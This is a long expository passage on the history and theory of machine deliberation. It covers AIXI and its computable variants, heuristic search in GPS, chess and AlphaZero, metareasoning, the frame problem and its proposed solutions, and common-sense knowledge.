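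$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$ that might be running the world. Its length is $\ell(q)$ bits, so simpler worlds count for more.
- The last sum covers every program that, on the universal computer $U$, would answer the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out.
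- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the final step $m$.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up the ways the world might respond, and each $\max_a$ picks the agent's best action at that point. They alternate because the agent can react to what it sees.
- $\arg\max$ means that the agent takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose only two programs fit what the agent has seen so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the first program, pressing a button earns 1 and leaving it alone earns nothing. Under the second, pressing earns nothing and leaving it alone earns 3. Pressing earns 0.8 on average and leaving it alone earns 0.6, so the agent presses the button.

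No computer can follow this rule exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. A computer could make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) indicate in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that getting the guesses to settle may require accepting an action that is only nearly the best.

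Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore describes a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it can expect. The algorithm works like this:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length $l_P$ and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
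2. Collect the programs that these proofs are about, and discard any longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on everything that has happened so far, stopping each after $t$ steps.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Each decision takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, and the preparation takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

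AIXItl compares many proposals before it acts, so it deliberates. Hutter likens it to a person who thinks of several reactions and estimates their consequences. He considers it inferior to human thinking only in the computing time it needs. The algorithm contains no theory of how people think, which suggests that someone could specify a capable deliberator without one.

However, AIXItl is guaranteed to match only programs that can back up their estimates with a short enough proof. A driver who brakes at the right moment can seldom prove what would have happened otherwise. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may choose well but take far too long to justify their choices.

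### What AIXI has to assume

The weights in AIXI's rule depend on the universal computer used to measure program length. Hibbard's rigged computer showed that this choice can change how agents rank. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can also ruin AIXI's behaviour.

Suppose a robot follows AIXI's rule, and its computer gives great weight to a world that is like the ordinary one except that anybody who ever turns right gets no reward from then on. As long as the robot turns left, its observations fit both worlds equally well, so experience never reduces the weight of the world where right turns end all reward. The robot will turn right only if turning left promises almost no reward. Such a computer need not differ much from an ordinary one. If "almost no reward" means a thousandth of the maximum, a program written for an ordinary computer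 needs only about ten extra bits to run on this one.

A forecaster who only predicts what comes next doesn't have this problem, because she sees the outcome whatever she predicts, whereas an agent may never see the results of the actions it avoids. Changing the computer therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes to her predictions.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, even one that does nothing, because for any agent some possible world rewards exactly what it does. They concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of computer. One can make an agent explore more, but it will then sometimes do things it expects to be disastrous.

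People start with a lot of relevant knowledge, some of it inborn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent that knew nothing about roads, although an ordinary self-driving car would do worse than that agent in worlds without driving. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops before it can learn that it should have recharged.

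AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. The player never has to consider that the game might change his brain, or that his brain might be too small to hold the whole game. A real deliberator has to consider both, because it is a small part of its world. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI itself. So if the world contains a second AIXI, the real world is not among those the first one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that proofs that assume the real world is among them then no longer apply.

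An agent that can predict its own behaviour also has trouble comparing its options. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is certain it will take the $5. If it uses conditional probability to work out the value of taking the $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

Some researchers have tried to repair AIXI. One version, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this may be closer to how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which we will follow. Another version considers a wider class of worlds, which can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

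### Working back from the goal

The woman at the station considered three or four options and ignored countless others. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to write down how people narrow a search in this way. They built a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and introduced it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958).

GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares what it has with what it wants, picks out a difference, and looks for a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule doesn't apply yet, GPS can set itself the subgoal of making it apply. One of its problems was to turn one logical statement into another:

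- **Start:** It is raining, and if Pam isn't driving, Quinn is.
- **Goal:** Quinn or Pam is driving, and it is raining.

GPS proceeds as follows:

1. The two halves are in the wrong order. A rule allows "A and B" to become "B and A", so GPS gets "If Pam isn't driving, Quinn is, and it is raining."
2. The part about driving has "if" where the goal has "or". GPS considers a rule that exchanges "or" for "and", but the rule doesn't fit an "if" statement. Making it fit would be no easier than the original task, so GPS drops the idea.
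3. Another rule turns "if not A, then B" into "A or B", which gives "Pam or Quinn is driving, and it is raining."
4. The names are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and reaches the goal.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes the last part of this trace. GPS had a dozen rules for such problems, so trying every sequence of three would have taken 1,728 attempts, even if each rule could apply to only one part of a statement. GPS needed only four attempts because its programmers had specified which rules reduce which differences.

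Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) also wanted to explain human thinking. They argued that a program can serve as a theory of problem solving because it predicts exactly which problems someone who follows it will solve and how long each will take. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) thought that means-ends analysis described human cognition in general, but could not by itself explain why people's performance varies or why they improve with practice. He proposed adding a measure of strength to each rule.

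### Counting chess moves

Means-ends analysis is less useful in chess, where an opponent may undo every step. A program can instead look ahead through the possible moves and replies. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead, four by each player, gives

$$35^8 \approx 2.25 \text{ trillion}$$

lines of play. A computer that examined a million lines a second would need 26 days for one move.

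Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't change which move comes out best. Suppose you have found that moving your knight keeps the game level. You then look at moving your bishop and see that your opponent could reply by taking your queen for nothing. You don't need to look at the other replies, because this one already makes the bishop move worse than the knight move.

How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it always happens to look at the best move first, the number of lines falls to

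$$35^4 + 35^4 - 1 = 3{,}001{,}249$$

and the computer needs only three seconds. In the worst order, it saves nothing. A program that knew the best order would not need to search, so real programs guess, for instance by looking at captures first. Even with ideal pruning, looking sixteen half-moves ahead would take about 4.5 trillion lines.

Most games are far longer than that, so a program has to stop searching before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead, perhaps by adding up the value of the pieces. This method is a heuristic, a rule that shortens a search but doesn't guarantee the best answer. It can fail because a player with more pieces may still be about to lose.

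### Searching where it looks promising

In the board game Go, a typical position allows about 250 moves, and nobody had managed to write a good rule for estimating who was ahead. In 2006 researchers made rapid progress with Monte Carlo tree search, which in its basic form repeats four steps:

1. Follow the moves already in the search tree, favouring those that have done well and those it has seldom tried.
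2. At the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Play the game to its end from there with random or nearly random moves.
4. Record the result for every move on the path that led there.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Good moves win more of these rough games, so the program tries them most, without needing a rule for judging positions. An approximation of AIXI also uses this kind of search, and it predicts with a limited method instead of using all possible programs. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

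AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, replaces the random games with a neural network. The network looks at a position and gives two things: a probability $P$ for each move, which reflects how promising it looks, and an estimate of who will win. At each point in the tree, the search chooses the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate found beyond that move, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is how often it has tried all the moves from that position, and $c$ sets how much it explores.

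Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average estimate of 0.55 and 79 tries, so it scores about 0.61. Move B has a probability of 0.3, an average estimate of 0.50 and 19 tries, so it scores 0.65. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average estimate, because B has been tried fewer times.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its search usually found better moves than its neural network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then guided a better search. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a leading chess program, by 155 games to 6, with the rest of 1,000 games drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Some later networks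 play chess well without any explicit search.

### Intelligence as heuristic search

In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon generalised from programs like GPS. They held that a symbol system, such as a computer or a brain, solves problems by producing symbol structures and changing them step by step until one is a solution. In GPS, these structures are logical statements. Because the number of possibilities grows so quickly, they thought intelligence consists largely of using knowledge to keep the search small.

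Three years earlier, the mathematician James Lighthill had been much gloomier about such programs in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that methods that work on small problems fail on large ones because of what he called the combinatorial explosion, the growth that takes a chess program from 35 lines to 2.25 trillion when it looks seven half-moves further ahead. He thought programs had succeeded mainly where people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject. Chess programs, for instance, relied on human players' knowledge and were still only as good as experienced amateurs. After his report, the British government cut most of its funding for AI research.

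Newell and Simon agreed with Lighthill that unguided search was hopeless. They disagreed with him about whether general methods could supply the guidance, and later results in chess counted against his view. Deep Blue relied on built-in chess knowledge when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to guide its search by playing millions of games. The rules determined exactly who had won each game, however, and few everyday decisions can be repeated so often or judged so clearly.

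A search also needs a space of possibilities, a set of moves and a test for success. In the raining and driving problem, people gave GPS the two statements, the rules for changing them and a table of which differences each rule could reduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought picking out what matters in this way was the hard part. AlphaZero learned its own equivalent of that table, but its designers still supplied the board, the legal moves and the definition of a win. Its successor MuZero learned to predict how a game would go without being given the rules, though it still got the list of possible actions and the results from outside.

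A program with the options "bus", "taxi" and "stay at home" could compare them, but the woman at the station had to change the problem to find the phone call. Levin search can avoid this difficulty because its space contains every program, but it still needs a test, and its running time is multiplied by the factor of $2^{l(p)}$. Newell and Simon's hypothesis may therefore be right about how people solve a problem once they have framed it, but it doesn't explain how they frame it.

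### Deciding when to stop

Any practical search has to stop before it has checked every option. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave programs a rule for when to stop. They defined the value of a computation as its expected gain minus the loss from the delay it causes. The program runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when none has a value above zero. A chess player with only one legal move should therefore play it at once, because thinking can't change the choice.

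Working out exactly how much a calculation is worth would use up the time that the rule is supposed to save, because a program would have to consider every possible result and every further calculation that each result might prompt. If it had ten possible calculations and could do up to eight in a row, it would have over 100 million sequences to consider before starting on the original problem. Comparing them would also take time, so a program that followed the rule strictly would first have to work out whether the comparison was worth making, then whether that was worth working out, and so on.

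Russell and Wefald therefore used estimates that take little computation. The simplest assumes that the program will do one more calculation and then act. They built a program on this assumption to play Othello, and it did well against alpha-beta search while examining fewer positions. But the assumption can make a program stop too soon. Suppose each review of the £90 hotel would raise or lower the woman's estimate by £8 with equal probability. The other hotel is worth £100 to her, so one review could not change her choice, and under this assumption she would read none. But there is a one in four chance that two reviews would both be good and raise the estimate to £106, which is £6 more than the other hotel, so reading both is worth £1.50 on average.

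## Representation and the problem of what is relevant

A woman comparing hotels assumes that booking a room will not change the colour of her front door or cancel her train home. A program that plans by reasoning from stored statements needs someone to supply even these obvious facts. A system's representation is the form in which it stores what it treats as true about the world. In AI's first decades, many researchers thought formal logic was the best representation because a program could use it to prove that a plan would work before carrying it out.

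In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into a representation from which the solutions to problems follow and a mechanism that finds those solutions. They thought most earlier work had gone into the mechanism, so they wrote about the representation. They also considered evolving an intelligent program by simulated natural selection, without understanding how it worked. They thought this might succeed but would be dangerous, because such a program "might get out of control". They expected that trying to understand intelligence would succeed sooner.

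### Describing actions in logic

Their notation treats the world as a series of situations. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant, so nobody can describe one fully, but a programmer can state some facts about it. Facts that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether a safe is open, are called fluents. The expression $\mathrm{result}(p, a, s)$ stands for the situation that follows when person $p$ does action $a$ in situation $s$. The rule for opening a safe $f$ with a key $k$ is then

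$$\mathrm{has}(p,k,s) \land \mathrm{fits}(k,f) \land \mathrm{at}(p,f,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{open}(f,\ \mathrm{result}(p,\ \mathrm{opens}(f,k),\ s))$$

If a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe will be open after she uses the key.

McCarthy and Hayes then tried a two-step plan in which someone looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote down seven premises, including that the friend is at home and that the caller has a telephone. These were not enough to prove that the two would end up talking, because they did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone vanish or sends the friend out of the house. The proof worked once they added that, after the number is looked up, the caller still has a telephone and the friend is still at home, but they admitted that this addition was ad hoc.

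A frame axiom is a statement that an action leaves some fact unchanged, and a program needs one for nearly every pairing of an action with a fact. With 100 actions and 100 changeable facts, there are 10,000 pairings. If each action changes two facts, 200 pairings are effects and the other 9,800 each need a frame axiom. The original frame problem is how to describe what actions do without writing out all these axioms.

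### Why simple default rules fail

The obvious remedy is a rule that everything stays as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express it, because new information must be able to overturn the rule's conclusions, and in classical logic adding a statement never removes a conclusion. For example, you would normally conclude that moving a chair doesn't change its colour, but you would drop that conclusion if you learned that somebody had moved it into a pot of paint.

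Researchers developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, a fact stays true after an action unless that combination of fact and action is "abnormal", and the only abnormalities are those that the other statements imply.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. The axioms state that loading a gun makes it loaded and that a shot from a loaded gun kills. They mention no effect of waiting, so the gun ought to stay loaded and the man ought to die. But two histories fit the axioms equally well:

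| | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | gun loaded, man alive | gun loaded, man alive |
| After waiting | gun loaded, man alive | gun not loaded, man alive |
| After shooting | man dead | man alive |
| Abnormality | the man stops being alive when shot | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each history has one abnormality that can't be removed, so neither counts as more normal than the other. The logic allows only conclusions that are true in both histories, so it doesn't determine whether the man is dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in three non-monotonic logics.

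People prefer the expected history because they reason forwards in time, so one repair is to choose the history in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, but Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. The repair also fails when people reason backwards. If you park your car on Monday and find it gone on Friday, this rule implies that the thief came just before you looked. Hanks and McDermott concluded that the rule for choosing between histories was the real theory of reasoning, that people had to justify this rule separately for each kind of problem, and that the logic itself contributed little.

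### One statement for each fact

In 1991 the computer scientist Ray Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. His idea was to organise the knowledge by fact instead of by action. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, illustrate it with the fact that an object is broken:

1. List everything that can make the fact true. A fragile object breaks if somebody drops it, and any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it.
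2. List everything that can make the fact false. In this case, somebody can repair the object.
3. Assume that both lists are complete. If an object was whole before an action and is broken afterwards, the action must have been a drop or an explosion.
4. Combine the lists. An object is broken after an action if and only if the action was one that breaks it, or it was broken already and the action was not a repair.

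The general form, called a successor-state axiom, is

$$F(\mathrm{do}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma^{+}_{F}(a,s) \lor \bigl(F(s) \land \lnot\,\gamma^{-}_{F}(a,s)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the fact, $\mathrm{do}(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\gamma^{+}_{F}$ and $\gamma^{-}_{F}$ hold when the action makes the fact true or false, respectively. The axiom applies to every action, so it already implies that opening a door or electing a prime minister does not break a vase. In the shooting example, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action was not unloading it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it is still loaded and the man dies.

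*Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) compares how many axioms the two methods need to describe $A$ actions and $F$ facts. Reiter's method needs $F + A$ axioms, one for each fact and one for each action to state when it is possible. The old method needed up to $2FA$ frame axioms, because each pairing of an action with a fact could require one axiom to state that the fact stays true if it was true, and another to state that it stays false if it was false. For 100 actions and 100 facts, that is 200 axioms instead of up to 20,000. The new axioms are also fairly short, since few actions affect any given fact. The count omits the nearly 5,000 statements needed to say that differently named actions are different, but a computer can generate those mechanically.

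Reiter himself claimed only that his method "sometimes" solves the frame problem. It assumes that each action has a definite result, unlike a coin toss, and that somebody has already worked out the side effects. If there is a spoon in a cup, moving the cup moves the spoon, so the list of actions that change the spoon's position has to include moving whatever contains it. Other researchers have extended the method to many such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Course slides from York University describe it as solved only as a problem of representation, and only when actions are deterministic.

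Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls the remaining difficulty the inferential frame problem. Suppose a robot keeps track of 100 facts through 50 actions, each of which changes two facts. If its program deduces every fact again after each action, it makes 5,000 deductions to track 100 changes. Thielscher's axioms instead describe how each action changes the state as a whole, so the unchanged facts carry over together.

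The axioms also do not settle when an action will succeed. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that the telephone plan could fail because the page was missing, the caller was blind or the telephone company had printed the wrong number, and that one could extend this list indefinitely. Reiter's method leaves out such minor obstacles. This is usually harmless in practice, but a person has to decide which obstacles are minor.

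### Three robots and a bomb

A person also has to list what can make each fact true or false, and is most likely to get the lists right in a small world, such as a few blocks on a table. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story to show what happens without such help. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has that fact in its memory but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

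The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof of the same kind when the bomb explodes. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes again while this robot is outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

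Dennett's story illustrates a wider form of the frame problem, which is how a system with a great many beliefs can find, in time, the few that matter to what it is doing. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regarded such wider problems as "merely superficially related" to the one in logic. A shorter set of axioms would not have saved the third robot, but Reiter's assumption that the lists are complete is only reliable if somebody has judged well what matters, and the robot would have to make that judgment itself.

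Drew McDermott, one of the two researchers who devised the Yale shooting problem, wrote that most AI programs of the time updated only the stored facts that an action was known to affect. He called this letting sleeping dogs lie. A robot that took a cup from a cupboard would update its records of the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. This saves a great deal of computation, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's position would now be wrong.

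### Fodor's argument from the whole belief system

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no improvement of this kind would be enough. A robot can safely leave the rest of its beliefs alone only if it knows that it has revised all those that needed revising. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that it defeats any program that reasons by manipulating sentence-like representations:

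1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any decision. The woman at the station had no rule linking cancelled trains to telephones, but her knowledge that the meeting could be a call settled the matter.
2. How much a belief matters depends on the other beliefs. In Fodor's example, learning that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive.
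3. A program of this kind works on a few representations at a time, and what it does with them depends on their form. The sentence "there will be no wind" has the same form whether you are sailing or driving.
4. The program must therefore either examine the whole set of beliefs at each step, which would take far too long, or examine a part and risk missing what matters.

A computer can search a large memory quickly if it is told what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But the user has to supply the words. The woman could easily have remembered that her meeting might be a phone call if somebody had asked her about it. Fodor's question is how she thought of it without being asked.

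Fodor also attacked the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. Reiter's method would need only one axiom for fridgeons, and no engineer would include them anyway. The example shows that the law holds only for a sensible choice of facts, which the programmer makes before the program starts.

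### Heuristics and the global workspace

The most common reply is that people don't meet Fodor's standard either. They forget the spoon in the cup they are moving, and novice chess players miss consequences of what they can see on the board. A robot could also use a heuristic, such as considering only objects that touch the one it is moving, and accept occasional mistakes. Fodor answered that this leaves the original question open, because somebody still has to decide what the heuristic should treat as relevant, and a rule that works for moving cups won't work for planning a holiday.

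This is a good objection to writing the rule down, but a weaker one to programs in general. If a computer could simulate a brain closely enough, as the known physics suggests, then some program would find relevant beliefs about as well as a person does. Fodor's argument would then apply only to programs that reason from explicit statements. A program could also learn the line between relevant and irrelevant beliefs by trial and error, as AlphaZero learned which moves to examine, so nobody would need to be able to state where the line is or why.

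Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Bernard Baars, a psychologist, suggested in 2005 how a mind might be organised to avoid the problem. They drew on Baars's theory that the brain contains many specialist processes, which run at the same time and compete to put information into a "global workspace" that can hold very little. Everything that gets in goes out to all the specialists. In the woman's case, the news of the cancelled train would reach every specialist at once. One that deals with her diary might respond with a reminder of the meeting. That reminder would also go out to all of them, and another specialist might respond that such meetings can take place by phone.

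No central process has to survey all her beliefs, because each specialist checks only whether the current message concerns its own subject. Adding more specialists needn't slow her down, because they work in parallel. This answers the claim that the whole set takes too long to examine, but it explains less about how she chooses correctly. Several specialists will usually respond, and for the useful response to win the competition, the strength of each bid must already reflect its relevance. Shanahan and Baars spread the judgment of relevance over many processes, but each process still needs a way to make its part of that judgment.

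### Dreyfus on skill and context

Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that programmers did the hard part of GPS's work for it, thought that trying to write rules for relevance was a mistake from the start. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, which effects matter depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. A programmer could write a rule for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it is in. It can do that only by noticing the relevant features of the scene, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

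Hubert Dreyfus developed his positive account of skill with his brother Stuart, an engineer. They described learners who begin with rules and later stop using them. A beginner changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an experienced driver goes by the feel and sound of the car and often can't say what she responded to. On this view, an expert who states rules for an AI programmer is giving him the beginner's version of her skill. Defenders of hand-written programs replied that the expert might be following rules without being aware of them. The driver's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that she isn't following one, because people can't describe most of what their brains do.

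Later AI supported one part of Dreyfus's case and weakened another. Programmers never managed to write rules that let a machine recognise a dog in a photograph or judge a Go position as strong players do. From about 2012, neural networks trained on examples could recognise dogs well, and within a few years they could judge Go positions too, though their designers wrote no rules for either task. This is what one would expect if Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. But a trained network is still a program that a computer runs by following exact arithmetical instructions, so a computer can have skills that nobody can put into rules.

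In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they had bodies and needs like ours. Language models have neither, yet they cope with changes of context far better than any hand-written program did, which counts heavily against the stronger form of his doubt. They don't refute his regress argument, which was about explicit rules for recognising contexts, because nobody gave them such rules.

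### Robots without a model, and a theorem about models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to the troubles of logic by building robots with no central description of the world, which he and his students at MIT began doing in the mid-1980s. Each robot had several layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors. In one early robot, the lowest layer steered it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer kept a map of the room for the others to use. Brooks said that the world served as its own best model. When somebody moved a chair, the robot had no stored record of the chair to correct, and its sensors detected the chair in its new position.

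These robots moved around cluttered offices at a time when robots that planned with a full model often needed a tidy room and a long time to act. The logical frame problem doesn't arise for the office robots, but Dreyfus thought they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to what those features mean at the time. A robot built this way to collect drinks cans could not notice that a can was evidence in a burglary unless someone added a layer for burglaries.

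A 2025 theorem bears on how far Brooks's approach can go. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its surroundings. This model consists of the probabilities of what happens after each action in each state. The proof shows how to extract them by offering the agent choices.

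For example, suppose a stiff door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of either pressing a left button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or pressing a right button and then having it open more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 6, the right button gives the better chance of success, at 65 per cent. If $k$ is 7, the left button does, at 62 per cent. A capable robot therefore switches from right to left when $k$ goes from 6 to 7, and the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More pushes give a more accurate estimate, and the experimenter can use similar choices to find the probabilities for other actions.

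The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent can see the whole current state and always has at least two actions.
- For every goal in a large family, up to a certain number of steps, the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible.

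The recovered model gets more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not reveal any useful model. Brooks's robots had a few built-in goals, so they are consistent with the theorem. The theorem counts against the hope of extending Brooks's approach to human deliberation without ever ending up with a model.

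But the theorem doesn't show that the logicians were right. "Contain" means that an observer could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent might store them in a form nobody can read, and might never consult them as a separate step. Real agents also see only part of the world. And the theorem doesn't account for how long the agent takes to choose. Dennett's second and third robots were destroyed because they took too long. With a complete model, they could predict what pulling the wagon does to the walls as well as to the bomb, but they would still have to consider the bomb first.

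### Five levels with deliberation at the top

If neither logic nor simple reflexes were enough, a mind might need many different parts, each carefully designed. Yudkowsky (2002) took this view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", meaning that they looked for one simple principle behind intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. He compared the parts of a mind to organs. A heart is specialised, but the whole body fails without it, and he thought a mind would likewise fail without any one of several parts that depend on each other.

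His design had five levels, each built on the one before:

1. **Code**, the program instructions on which everything else runs.
2. **Sensory modalities**, such as sight, which also let a mind picture things that aren't there.
3. **Concepts**, which the mind draws from sensory experience and can apply to mental images.
4. **Thoughts**, which combine concepts into a structure, much as a sentence combines words.
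5. **Deliberation**, a series of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or solves a problem.

In this design, a programmer can't write deliberation directly, because deliberation needs the four levels beneath it. Yudkowsky criticised early AI researchers for assuming that a mind could do without senses. He called semantic networks, in which labelled links join words such as "cat" and "animal", "poisonous to AI research". He didn't expect designers to have to finish every part by hand, since a primitive version of the whole system might help to improve itself. But he warned that even a primitive version would not be simple, and that the problem would always be harder than it looked.

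Yudkowsky later abandoned the design. His autobiographical essays of 2008 describe how he came to want exact mathematical accounts of reasoning, based on probability and decision theory, instead of ideas that merely sounded plausible. Later evidence also weakened the assumption that a capable system needs so many hand-made parts. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned in much the same way, used just one neural network and a search to become better at Go than any human. Hanson had long expected progress to need a great many separate tools, while Yudkowsky had expected it to need fewer. After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the argument with Hanson.

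## Common-sense knowledge

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from the rules alone because nothing outside the board affects the game, but a program that plans a journey needs to know how people, cars and airports behave. In 1959 John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. People would tell it facts as logical sentences, and it would deduce everyday conclusions from them. They could improve its behaviour by telling it new facts, without rewriting its code.

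McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program has the facts that the desk and the car are at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules that one can walk between places in a home and drive between places in a county. It deduces from these that the man should start by walking to his car.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard McCarthy present the paper and said, in *Discussion of the Paper*, that it belonged in a journal of "half-baked ideas". He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper than driving, or the man might do better to cancel his flight, and that the right choice depends on the time and the distance, which the example left out. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that mattered. Dennett's robots were later destroyed because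 they couldn't solve this problem.

McCarthy replied that he had meant to illustrate a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. He said he used general rules because nobody remembers a separate sentence for every pair of places in a county, which would mean nearly half a million sentences for 1,000 places. He thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved. Bar-Hillel expected the larger problem to be harder by many orders of magnitude. Ten years later, McCarthy still had to patch his telephone plan with ad hoc premises, which suggests that Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth.

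### Why people leave it unsaid

People know some things that they can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up in 1966 by saying that we know more than we can tell. For example, you can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi also worked out how cyclists keep their balance. They steer into the fall, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

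Other common sense is easy to state but too obvious to mention. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1995) pointed out that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

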